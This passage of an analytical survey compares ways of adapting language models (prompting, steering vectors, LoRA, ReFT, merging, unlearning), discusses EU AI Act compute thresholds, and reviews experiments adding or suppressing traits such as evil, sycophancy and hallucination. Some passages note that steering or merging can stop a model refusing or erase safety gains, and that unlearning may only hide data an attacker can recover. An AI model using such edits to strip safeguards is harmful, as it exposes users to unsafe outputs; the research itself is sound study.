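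The label "inference-time" could mislead that company, though, about which methods it can use. Bai and colleagues describe decoding strategies as black-box methods that work with models available only through an API. Pan and colleagues say that none of the methods in their middle group work with closed models. For some of these, Dong and colleagues explain that OpenAI's chat API returned probabilities for only part of the vocabulary, so methods that need the full distribution wouldn't work. Steering needs even more access, because the operator has to change activations inside the model. Of the five situations above, steering suits a team that is short of computing power or wants a different tone, but a team without access to the model's internals can't use it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that steering can also damage general abilities.

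The division works better if the question is whether this particular team has to train anything:

| What the team does | Usual label | Does it have to train anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a prompt with three examples | Inference-time | No |
| Computes a contrastive steering vector | Inference-time | No, but it needs examples and access to activations |
| Trains a steering vector on preferences | Training-time or inference-time, depending on the survey | Yes |
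| Trains an adapter | Training-time | Yes |
| Uses an adapter that someone else published | Training-time | No |
| Guides decoding with a reward model | Inference-time | Only if no suitable reward model exists |
| Averages two published models | No settled label | No |

The usual label correctly indicates whether a team has to train anything for prompts, contrastive vectors and new adapters. It is misleading for a published adapter, which counts as a training method even though the team doesn't have to train it. It can also mislead for guided decoding, where it suggests that no training is necessary, but a company with an unusual content policy might have to train a new reward model first. A survey would be more useful here if it described the training each method requires, including the training of any helper model, instead of only classifying the method as training or inference.

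A second defence is that a developer can't anticipate every local law, new policy or attack while training a model, as Bai and colleagues point out. Inference-time controls let an operator respond to these later and apply different rules to different requests. Retraining for each new rule would be much slower. Some guardrails can also record a risk score and the relevant policy for each query, for an auditor to check. These are good reasons to distinguish a change that applies to one request from a change to everybody's model, but an adapter attached to one request offers the same flexibility and is still classed as training.

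The division is also useful in unlearning. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) groups changes to inputs, logits and activations as inference-time because the original weights stay intact. One example, ARIA, steers the residual stream when a prompt involves a sensitive concept. According to the paper, such methods leave no changed weights to inspect as evidence of deletion. If a person asks a company to remove private information and the company only steers the model away from it, anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the steering. An auditor can therefore correctly treat the inference-time label as a sign that the information may still be in the weights.

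A changed weight file is weaker evidence of deletion than it may seem. Bai and colleagues warn that pruning, editing and unlearning can all suppress information without erasing it, and that an attacker may be able to recover it. A company could also store a steering vector as a bias and present the new weight file as proof of deletion, without having deleted anything. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* describes a mixed method, GAPVEIL, which accepts or rejects text during generation using a separate, explicitly unlearned model as a reference. This gives the auditor changed weights to examine, although the protection works through sampling.

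## Schemes with a third category or several axes

Steering, adapters and merging might be easier to place if surveys used more than two groups. In 2026, Ostermann and colleagues added a third category for changes to activations, while Afdideh and colleagues described every technique by six properties instead of using a single list. Regulators also need to classify modifications, because a company that modifies somebody else's model may take on new legal duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sort modifications by how much computation they took.

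### Weights, inputs and activations

Ostermann and colleagues define "adaptation" as changing what a finished model does, and sort methods by where the change happens. Fine-tuning and LoRA change the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. They picture the weights as a landscape that the model's computation crosses. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt sets the starting point, and steering pushes the computation off its path partway across.

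Their argument for the third category has five steps:

1. Adaptation is "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements". The mechanism is secondary.
2. Models represent many concepts roughly as directions in their activations, and behaviour depends on the path the activations take. Changing the activations is therefore a direct way to change behaviour.
3. Experiments show that steering does this reliably for instruction following, truthfulness, refusal and choice of language, among other things.
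4. Steering is therefore a form of adaptation and more than a tool for studying models.
5. It changes neither weights nor inputs, so it is a distinct form.

The definition in the first step is broad enough to include steering, but it also includes guided decoding. A decoder that uses a reward model to pick tokens changes behaviour systematically, but not in any of the three places. A scheme that sorts methods by where they make the change therefore needs a fourth category for token selection.

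The third step is the weakest. Several of the earlier studies found that steering effects varied widely between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Ostermann and colleagues themselves limit their reliability rating for contrastive vectors to test data that resemble the data used to build the vector. If reliability is part of the definition, a method that works for honesty but not for sycophancy counts as adaptation only when it is used for honesty. It would be simpler to define adaptation by its purpose and use the ratings to record how well it works.

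They also counted papers to show that steering has become common enough to need a place in such schemes. The number of abstracts mentioning steering at NeurIPS and the main language-processing conferences rose from 3 in 2020 to 188 in 2025, when 1,795 mentioned prompting. The count is rough because a search for "steer" also finds papers that use the word for decoding, as Berdoz and colleagues do.

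### What the ratings compare

Ostermann and colleagues rate each method on eight criteria. A plus means that published work commonly shows the method has the property, and a minus means that it regularly reports a limitation or drawback. A zero can mean mixed evidence, strong dependence on the task, or too little research.

One scheme divides steering into three kinds. Difference-based steering uses contrastive vectors. Optimisation-based steering learns the edit by gradient training, as ReFT does. Dictionary-based steering strengthens or weakens a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations down into many simple features.

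| Criterion | LoRA | Difference-based | Optimisation-based | Dictionary-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (stable results on similar inputs) | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation (works in new settings) | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity (leaves other behaviour alone) | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability (combines with other changes) | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
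| Usability | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | + | + | + |

Full fine-tuning, for comparison, gets a minus on everything except reliability and generalisation.

LoRA and difference-based steering both get five pluses, though not on the same five criteria. LoRA's only minus is for usability, because it needs training infrastructure and tuning. Steering gets a zero for usability, because someone has to find the right layer and strength by trial and error.

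The zeros are hard to interpret because they are given for different reasons. Contrastive vectors get a zero on composability because vectors that are not at right angles can interfere with each other, while ReFT gets one because hardly anyone has tried combining several of its edits. A developer who needs to combine five behaviours would want to know whether a zero reflects possible interference or a lack of testing.

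Some cells also rest on different kinds of evidence. For specificity, Ostermann and colleagues support the plus for contrastive steering with a measurement, a loss of only 2–4% on the MMLU exam. They support LoRA's zero by observing that it adapts a model to a whole task and doesn't offer fine control of behaviour. This describes how people have mostly used LoRA, and they give no measurement of damage to other abilities. An adapter trained on the same honest and dishonest answers used to build a steering vector might do just as well. The plus for steering also looks generous, since fixed honesty steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13 points in the experiment by Herbster and colleagues.

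The paper's composability rating for LoRA is uncertain. The main text describes combining several LoRA modules cleanly as still challenging, but the appendix gives LoRA a plus on the grounds that developers can combine independently trained modules without further training.

Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They summarise other people's results and ran no experiments, so their table is best read as a guide to the literature. It can't settle whether steering or LoRA would work better for a particular job.

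### Where the third category slips

They claim "the absence of gradient computation" as an advantage of steering, since it lets a team deploy steering without the infrastructure for retraining. Of their three kinds of steering, only contrastive vectors fully have this advantage. They also count ReFT as steering, but they say in their appendix that training it takes resources comparable to LoRA and similar methods. The third kind uses a sparse autoencoder, which needs even more training, often on 8 billion or more recorded activations.

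Ostermann and colleagues group soft prompts with LoRA and other efficient fine-tuning methods because gradient training produces them, but they classify ReFT by where it acts. Either rule would work if they applied it throughout. Sorting by location would move soft prompts to the prompting group, since they change the input. Sorting by training would move ReFT next to LoRA.

Merging hardly features in the scheme, although it would fit under "changes to weights". It appears mainly through a misplaced citation. Ostermann and colleagues cite work by Ilharco and colleagues on task vectors as evidence that steering vectors can be combined. Task vectors are differences between weights, so this is evidence about merging, which has no row in the comparison. The training-free survey by Pan and colleagues made the same mistake with Chat Vector. Correcting the citation in Ostermann and colleagues' paper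 probably wouldn't change the rating, which is already a zero, and they also cite earlier work on adding steering vectors for sentiment and topic.

Ostermann and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning or RLHF for global, lasting changes, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for conditional or temporary changes. They describe LoRA and its relatives as non-persistent and modular, which is accurate when a server attaches an adapter to one request. Either steering or an adapter could then make a temporary change, and a team would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether it has the resources to train anything.

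### Six properties for each technique

Afdideh and colleagues had a practical reason to want more detail. Companies that change an approved medical device have to document the change, and the paper argues that stating only that a model "was updated" is not enough. It covers 48 techniques, most of them outside the scope of alignment, and describes each one by:

- **Mechanism:** what changes
- **Goal:** why someone makes the change
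- **Data requirements:** what data it needs
- **Persistence:** how long it lasts
- **Scope:** how much of the model it affects
- **Model type:** which kinds of model it suits

All three methods suit large language models, so the last property doesn't separate them. The others do:

| Property | LoRA and other adapters | Merging and task arithmetic | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Parametric update, by gradient training | Parameter composition, by arithmetic on weights | Activation-space manipulation |
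| Goal | Task specialisation, computational efficiency | Includes computational efficiency | Includes safety |
| Data requirements | Small labelled set | None beyond the models' parameters | Small labelled set or unlabelled data |
| Persistence | Permanent | Permanent | Transient |
| Scope | Part of the model, or a removable module | The whole model, as a fusion of its parents | Activations only |

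This scheme clearly improves on surveys that have no heading for merging. It classes merging as permanent, like fine-tuning, but gives it a separate mechanism, so readers can see that merging changes the weights without gradient training. If a developer learns the merging scales by gradient descent, as in AdaMerging, the profile can list both mechanisms.

The scheme also handles test-time adaptation, which is hard to place in any two-way division. This technique trains a model's weights with gradients during inference, then restores the old weights. Afdideh and colleagues can record both facts by classifying it as a parametric update with transient persistence.

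Under the scope of a merge, they call the result a "fused composition", a model whose behaviour nobody can trace to a single parent, and they recommend retesting all of it. The Gemma merges described earlier support this recommendation, since nobody could have predicted their loss of safety from the parents' average. However, they also treat removing one component of a fused model as impossible without restoring a full checkpoint, which is too strong a claim for plain task arithmetic. The merged mathematics and coding model in the earlier example was (1.15, 2.25). Subtracting half the coding vector, (−0.05, 0.3), gives (1.2, 1.95), which is exactly the base model plus half the mathematics vector. TIES-Merging is harder to undo this way, because the changes it discards depend on which models are merged.

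Persistence is more complicated than the table shows. Steering is transient because the added vector does not change the weights. But Afdideh and colleagues label a stored collection of steering vectors "version-persistent", meaning that the weights stay the same while the system relies on the vectors and keeps them under version control. They recommend documenting the persistence of the weights separately from that of the system. This is sensible because a company could add the same honesty vector to every answer for a year, and its users would not think of that as temporary.

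A stored collection of adapters is a similar case, but the standard profile lists adapters as permanent and records the unchanged base model only under scope. The paper allows for such cases because it calls its profiles typical rather than universal, and it recommends that developers describe what they actually deployed. An operator who follows this advice could list a per-request adapter differently from one merged into the base model.

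### Two techniques in the wrong place

Afdideh and colleagues define a parametric update as one that uses gradient descent to change the model's weights. They classify ReFT as a parametric update, although it leaves those weights frozen. The two schemes published in 2026 therefore classify ReFT differently, even though one of them has six dimensions.

The trouble is that "mechanism" combines two of the four questions, what changes and how someone computed the change:

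| What changes | Computed by gradient training | Computed by arithmetic or a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Parametric update | Parameter composition |
| Activations | ReFT under parametric update, trained vectors under activation-space manipulation | Activation-space manipulation |

Three of the four combinations have a natural category. The fourth doesn't, and its techniques are classified on both sides. An appendix to the paper discusses techniques that are hard to classify. For example, it notes that unlearning by subtracting a task vector is the same operation as task arithmetic with a minus sign. The discussion doesn't mention ReFT.

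The misplacement has a measurable effect. To compare two techniques, Afdideh and colleagues calculate a distance for each property:

distance = 1 − (categories in common / categories that either technique has)

They then average the six distances, so 0 means identical profiles and 1 means nothing in common. LoRA and ReFT match on mechanism, data and persistence and are 0.5 apart on each of the other three axes, so their average is 1.5/6 = 0.25. ReFT and steering are 1 apart on mechanism, persistence and scope, so their average is at least 3/6 = 0.5. ReFT is therefore much closer to LoRA than to steering by this measure. Someone who mainly cares about training costs may agree, but a server running ReFT has to change activations, just as it does for steering.

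The scheme has a similar problem with LEACE, the concept-erasure formula. It lists LEACE as a permanent change to part of the model's weights, which is true only when a developer can build the edit into a layer. Otherwise, the developer has to apply the formula to the activations as the model runs. The appendix also gives LEACE's mechanism as "parameter-only", which is a data category for techniques that need no data. The paper's main table correctly lists LEACE as needing a small labelled set, because the formula depends on the average activation for each value of the feature.

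### Sorting by computation

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider is normally whoever develops the model and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies an existing model becomes the provider of a new one.

The European Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

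A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The modifier's duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the modifier also has to assess and reduce that risk.

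The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training examples. Training on the same extra data therefore takes more computation in a larger model. A company could exceed a fixed threshold by modifying a large model but stay below it when making the same modification to a small one.

These methods fall far below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, and running the model takes two. Training a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold, a third of that, would be 2.4 × 10²³.

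| Modification | Operations | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 50,000 |
| Contrastive vector from 500 pairs of 100-token texts | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 150 million |
| Averaging 12 fine-tuned versions | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | About 1 in a trillion |

LoRA would take somewhat less computation than full fine-tuning on the same data. The total for the merge should arguably include the fine-tuning that produced the 12 versions. At 100 million tokens each, that would raise the fraction to about 1 in 4,200.

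Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that measuring computation can miss powerful changes that need little of it. According to Afdideh and colleagues, these changes include steering and knowledge editing (rewriting individual facts stored in the weights). Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid legal test in which computation is only one element.

The evidence on merging supports schemes with a third category or several axes. The merge that erased the aligned Qwen model's safety gain took only a few operations per weight. The European Commission bases its relative threshold on the observation that modifications typically involve training on additional data. Merges and contrastive vectors involve no such training, so that reasoning doesn't extend to them.

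The threshold is easier to defend as a rule about paperwork. Someone who averages two published models has no new training data to summarise, and making every such person a provider would burden thousands of hobbyists for little benefit. The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It justifies the duties for large modifications of the riskiest models partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee their effects. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of modifications that take little compute, for example by testing how easily others could use steering to stop its model from refusing. That seems fair, although no provider could test every merge with someone else's model.

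The European Commission's guidelines also treat computation as only an indicator. They call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and say that every case needs its own assessment. A steering vector with drastic effects could therefore, in principle, make somebody a provider. A company would probably not learn this from the Commission's *General FAQ*, which says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. Neither document is legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines.

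Sorting by computation has the advantage over sorting by what changes that it puts equivalent edits in the same category, such as a vector added to activations and the same vector stored as a bias.

Neither the threshold nor the six properties would show a regulator how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. A vector that stops a model from refusing requests and one that makes it write in bullet points could have profiles that differ only in the goal, which is whatever the developer intended. Someone who merges other people's models to raise benchmark scores would have no reason to list safety as a goal, even if the merged model refuses less. To find out how much a modification matters, someone has to test the model before and after it.

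### What the extra axes cost

A full profile takes work to write and to read. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish nine mechanisms and 19 goals, and the mistake about LEACE suggests that even experts can mix up the dimensions. To help readers navigate the techniques, the paper also sorts them into nine families, such as "efficiency and composition", which brings back the single list that the six dimensions were meant to replace.

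Afdideh and colleagues use a silhouette score to test how well the families match the profiles. The score is close to 1 if members of a family are much more like each other than like outsiders, and close to 0 if there is little difference. The nine families scored 0.017. The most mixed family, which contains steering, unlearning and knowledge editing, has an average distance of 0.72 between members. The researchers take these results as support for their approach, because they show how much a single heading leaves out. The results also mean that a reader who looks only at the headings benefits little from the profiles.

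The score is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the same researchers wrote the profiles and drew up the families, and they gave all six properties equal weight. Whether a method uses a small or large set of labelled data therefore counts as much as whether it changes weights or activations. By this measure, LoRA is further from full fine-tuning (0.42) than from ReFT (0.25), partly because the researchers assumed in the profiles that full fine-tuning uses more data.

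One well-chosen property is often enough for a single decision. A team that can't train a model can sort methods by how they compute the change, which rules out ReFT and new adapters but leaves contrastive vectors and averaging. An engineer who runs the server can sort them by what they change, which shows that ReFT and steering both need access to activations. Afdideh and colleagues expect people to use the scheme this way, starting from the dimension that matters most to them. A single axis goes wrong when its categories follow different rules, as with ReFT and soft prompts in the three-way scheme.

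The complete profile is more useful as a record of a deployed system, because a developer writes it only once per change and a later auditor may need to know about the data, persistence and scope together. Even then, it describes how a developer made a change and where the change sits, which can vary even when behaviour stays the same. For example, a steering vector added at run time counts as activation-space manipulation, transient, with a scope limited to activations. If the developer stores the same vector as a bias, the closest entries are parameter composition, permanent and part of the model. Half the profile changes, although the two models give the same answers apart from rounding.

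## Does the category predict how a method behaves?

The labels "training-time" and "inference-time" are most useful if methods with the same label behave alike. A developer could then use the label to predict, for example, whether a method will have a strong effect or do little damage to other abilities. Checking this means running methods from both groups on the same model, preferably with the same examples, which researchers seldom do. Ostermann and colleagues note that most work compares steering methods with each other or with prompting, and that comparisons with fine-tuning are limited.

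Most existing experiments use open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In many of them, the researchers tuned the strength of each edit and used another language model to judge the answers. Only the writing-style experiments of Kunda and colleagues come close to testing steering, adapters and merging on the same data.

### Strength of effect

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen ways of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. For each of 500 concepts, they had 72 responses that included the concept and 72 ordinary ones. Fine-tuning used only the responses that included the concept, while methods that needed a contrast used both kinds. They then gave the model new instructions, using five to choose the steering strength for each concept and five to score the result.

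A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. The table shows scores for the main methods, averaged over two layers of each model:

| Method | What changes | How someone computed it | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
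|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Input | A language model wrote it | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (the main version of ReFT) | Activations | Gradient training | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | Weights | Gradient training | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Weights | Gradient training | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations | Gradient training | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive vector | Activations | Averaging and subtraction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
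| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | Gradient training without concept labels | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Supervised steering vector | Activations | Gradient training | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Methods that change activations rank both near the top and at the bottom, so what a method changes is a poor predictor of its strength. How the change is computed is a better one. ReFT-r1 is a single vector trained both to detect a concept and to produce it. The researchers added it to the activations in the same way as the contrastive vector, but it scored more than twice as high.

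However, neither gradient training nor accurate concept detection guarantees a strong effect. The supervised steering vector came last, even though its training made the desired responses more probable. The contrastive vector was among the best at detecting which texts contained a concept, but it was much worse at making the model write about it.

Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in their single-layer experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained a vector, a low-rank update and a full weight update with the same loss, and also included a contrastive vector. On ten AxBench concepts, the scores out of 2 were:

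| Edit | How someone computed it | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Vector | Averaging and subtraction | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Vector | Supervised fine-tuning loss | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| LoRA | Supervised fine-tuning loss | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Full weight update | Supervised fine-tuning loss | 1.45 | 1.13 |

The trained vector did about as well as the weight updates on Gemma and better on Qwen, while the contrastive vector did much worse. The difference was even larger on a test of psychopathic tendencies, where the unedited Gemma scored 50%, the contrastive vector 53% and the trained vector 97%. There were exceptions, such as a test of power-seeking with Qwen, where the contrastive vector scored 3.17 out of 4 and LoRA with the same supervised loss scored 3.05.

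A trained vector with a fixed direction worked well here but failed in AxBench. The details of the training probably matter more than whether the vector was trained at all.

The quality of the direction can also change a method's rank. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench's test of sparse autoencoders was unfair because it relied on poor labels for their features. They instead matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. On several topics, steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained below prompting.

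Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts from those behind the LoRA score, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a separate strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues say they also tuned strength separately for every concept, so better labels are a more likely explanation for the gain. The judge is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept score of zero to some answers that clearly matched the requested topic.

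### Strong effects without gradient training

Some weight edits are strong even though nobody trained them. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, start with a contrastive steering vector and turn it into a change to the weights. As in Steer2Edit, the edit to each chosen matrix W has the form

α*uk*ᵀ

where *u* is the steering vector scaled to a length of 1 and α sets the strength. To find *k*, they break W down into a set of input directions, each with its own strength. They multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results, choosing the signs so that the edit pushes a typical input towards the trait.

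Suppose W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so its two input directions have strengths of 3 and 1. If a typical input is (2, −1), *k* is (3, −1). With α = 1, the edit adds 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7 units of *u* to that input. For an input of (0, 1), it adds −1 units, a small push in the opposite direction. A steering vector would add the same amount of its direction to both inputs.

Perin and colleagues tested this edit on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with three traits: evil, hallucination and sycophancy. They compared it with ordinary persona steering, Steer2Edit, and two methods that need fine-tuning: the ordinary task vector and contrastive weight steering. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025, fine-tunes one copy of the model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then uses the difference between their weights.

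For each method, they chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept coherence at 70 or more. They then reversed the sign of each edit and tried to suppress the trait while a prompt encouraged it. A language model judged the traits on a scale of 0 to 100. These are averages over both models and all three traits, with the changes in MMLU and GSM8K measured when adding the trait:

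| Method | What changes | Gradient training? | Trait when added | Trait when suppressed | MMLU change | GSM8K change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 6.1 | 83.3 | – | – |
| Persona steering | Activations | No | 54.6 | 42.3 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Steer2Edit | Weights | No | 57.8 | 8.1 | −6.2 | −6.6 |
| Training-free task vector | Weights | No | 84.7 | 3.4 | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| Task vector | Weights | Yes | 81.4 | 22.6 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
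| Contrastive weight steering | Weights | Yes | 88.9 | 5.9 | −1.1 | −12.4 |

The training-free task vector was about as strong as the two methods that needed fine-tuning and much stronger than steering, so what the method changes does seem to matter here. Perin and colleagues also applied their edit and ordinary steering at the same layer over a range of strengths, and their edit still gave a better trade-off between trait and MMLU scores. They suggest that the advantage comes from putting the change into the weights.

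That can't be the whole explanation, because an operator can store a constant steering vector in the weights as a bias without making it any stronger. A more likely reason is that their edit varies with the input. LoReFT's edit does too, and LoReFT was the strongest activation method in AxBench. How an edit responds to the input may therefore predict its strength better than whether it is in the weights or the activations.

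How a method behaves also depends on the task. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, build a contrastive vector from a model's own mistakes. If the model answers "London" when asked for the capital of France, the pair is that question with "Paris" and the same question with "London".

They tested this and two similar methods on three models with roughly 7 or 8 billion weights. On TruthfulQA, the vectors raised accuracy by 22% on average, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 9%. Adding a vector after fine-tuning gave a 27% gain. TruthfulQA is a small dataset, which may have limited fine-tuning more than averaging.

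Across 18 tasks, the largest gains were 34.8% on alignment (TruthfulQA and sycophancy), 10.1% on bias and 5.2% on moral judgement. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, only the DeepSeek model improved consistently. A vector may help a model choose among answers it can already produce but add little knowledge.

Results are similar for prompting with examples. Cui and Chen prompted the model with ten questions it had answered wrongly. Neither prompting nor steering was consistently better, but combining them raised scores on the alignment tasks by 16–18% over examples alone.

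### Damage to other abilities

Neither what a method changes nor how the change is computed predicts how much the method damages the model. Steer2Edit and the training-free task vector both turn a steering vector into a change to the weights without gradient training, but in experiments by Perin and colleagues, one lowered the MMLU score by 6.2 points and the other by 0.2.

The damage from a single method can also vary widely between edits. When Perin and colleagues used contrastive weight steering to make Llama more sycophantic, its GSM8K score stayed at about 77%. Making it hallucinate more lowered the score to 36%, and reversing that edit to suppress hallucination lowered it to 0.3%.

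The strength at which a method is applied predicts its behavior better than its category does. In AxBench, raising the strength made answers less relevant to the instruction for every steering method, and Xu and colleagues found a similar decline for vectors, adapters and full weight updates. Cui and Chen found that steering on most tasks changed MMLU scores little. The exceptions were TruthfulQA and sycophancy, the two tasks in the group with the largest gains.

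Perin and colleagues kept the strongest setting that passed the coherence test, so their figures show the damage near the limit of what each method can do. A developer who needs only a small change could use a weaker edit, which would probably do less damage.

### New inputs and larger models

To find out which kind of method generalises best, researchers would have to build several edits from the same examples and test them all on a different kind of input. These experiments do this only in part. AxBench uses instructions that weren't in the training data, but it tests for the same concepts in the same sort of answer.

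Perin and colleagues ran further tests on their own method, but not on the others. Suppressing evil in Llama raised its score on a test of moral judgement from 50.1% to 55.5%, and adding evil lowered it to 45.7%. Across six such tests, 11 of the 12 scores moved in the expected direction. The changes were small compared with those in the main experiment, where the same kind of edit raised Llama's evil score from 0 to 63.

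Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector also worked on a new benchmark and in a game of *Among Us*, but they didn't report results for an adapter trained on the same 50 scenarios. There is therefore little basis for saying that activation edits generalise better or worse than weight edits.

A method's rank can also depend on the size of the model. In AxBench, prompting and LoReFT were almost level on the 2-billion-weight model, but prompting was far ahead on the 9-billion-weight model. Larger models tend to follow written instructions better, so prompting may have a bigger advantage on today's leading models. The experiments here are too small to show whether it does.

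### Combining several changes

Merging has a reputation for combining changes well, and experiments by Kunda and colleagues support it. Adapters merged with plain task arithmetic produced the requested writing styles 78% of the time, compared with 27% for contrastive vectors. But the merged adapters acted at every layer, while the vectors acted at only one. Results also varied between merging methods, and TIES-Merging reached only 61%.

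Perin and colleagues found a different pattern when they combined edits to suppress all three traits in Llama at once. Lower trait scores are better:

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Persona steering | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| Training-free task vectors | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
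| Task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.4 | 1.5 |

Every edit except the first is a weight edit, and the weight edits include both the best and the worst combinations. Ordinary task vectors interfered with each other. The hallucination vector alone lowered the hallucination score to 26.0, but the score was 44.7 after the researchers added the other two vectors. Steering vectors, by contrast, suppressed every trait better together than alone, but the GSM8K score fell by 22 points.

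This test may make combining look easier than it is, because the traits overlap. In Qwen, the training-free edit against hallucination, used alone, lowered evil from 69.9 to almost zero and sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6. That left little of either trait for the other two edits to reduce. The three writing styles in the study by Kunda and colleagues are more independent, so they are a harder test.

Developers can also combine aims before training, by mixing the data. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares this with merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, three common aims of alignment. Data mixing trains a single model on a mixture of preference data, while merging trains a separate model for each aim and then combines the models. Both depend on gradient training and change the weights before use. They differ in whether the developer resolves conflicts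 between the aims in the data or in the finished weights.

Yang and colleagues conclude from tests on ten preference datasets and two model families that merging works better than mixing data. Their own merging method beat data mixing by 2–5% and earlier merging methods by 1–3%. They compared 12 merging methods with only three ways of mixing data, which gave merging more chances to produce the best result. Even so, the result is evidence that joint training does not always balance several aims better than merging models after training.

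The training method can also affect a merge. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA usually merge better than fully fine-tuned ones. With the same scaling, the LoRA versions scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, the scores listed for the pretrained models before merging are also higher for LoRA, so the two sets of figures may not be fully comparable.

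Knowing what a method changes and whether it uses gradients is not enough to predict how well its edits combine. A developer also needs to know how large the edits are and how much they overlap, and has to test them together.

### Running cost and removal

These methods differ in how much computation they add when the model runs. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, by the rule of thumb of two operations per weight. Adding a steering vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes another 4,096 operations per token, or about one for every four million the model already does. A merged model or a training-free task vector adds none, because the change is already in the weights. A 100-token prompt adds 100 tokens to process at the start of the conversation, unless the server has saved their keys and values.

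The inference-time category is a poor predictor of how much a method slows generation. It includes steering vectors, which add almost no delay, and DExperts and PPLM, which were much slower than the models they guided.

The work needed to prepare a change depends more on how someone computes it than on the method's category. Cui and Chen's whole procedure took about 100 seconds, and they estimate that reinforcement learning would take hours or days. But finding a good steering strength also takes work, and AxBench needed 70 answers per concept to choose one, because it tried 14 strengths on five instructions. Prompts and fine-tuned models had no such setting to tune.

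Storage depends partly on how many places a developer edits. Cui and Chen say that a steering vector takes up less than 10 kilobytes and an adapter about 50 megabytes, a difference of at least 5,000 times. Adila and colleagues report a smaller saving, with activation steering often using an order of magnitude fewer parameters.

None of these experiments measures how easily an operator can remove a change. An operator who has kept *u*, *k* and α can subtract a training-free task vector from the weights, as they could an ordinary task vector or a merged adapter. Removal therefore depends on where the operator stored the change and what records they kept, not on whether the original change came from gradients.

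Users may also try to undo a change through their prompts. Perin and colleagues' suppression test gives some idea of how well each method resists this, because its prompts encouraged the trait that the edit was meant to suppress. Persona steering left an average trait score of 42, compared with 3 for the training-free task vector. This comparison may be unfair to steering, since the researchers reused strengths they had chosen for adding traits.

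These comparisons don't test how much fine-tuning it would take to bring back a trait that a weight edit has suppressed.
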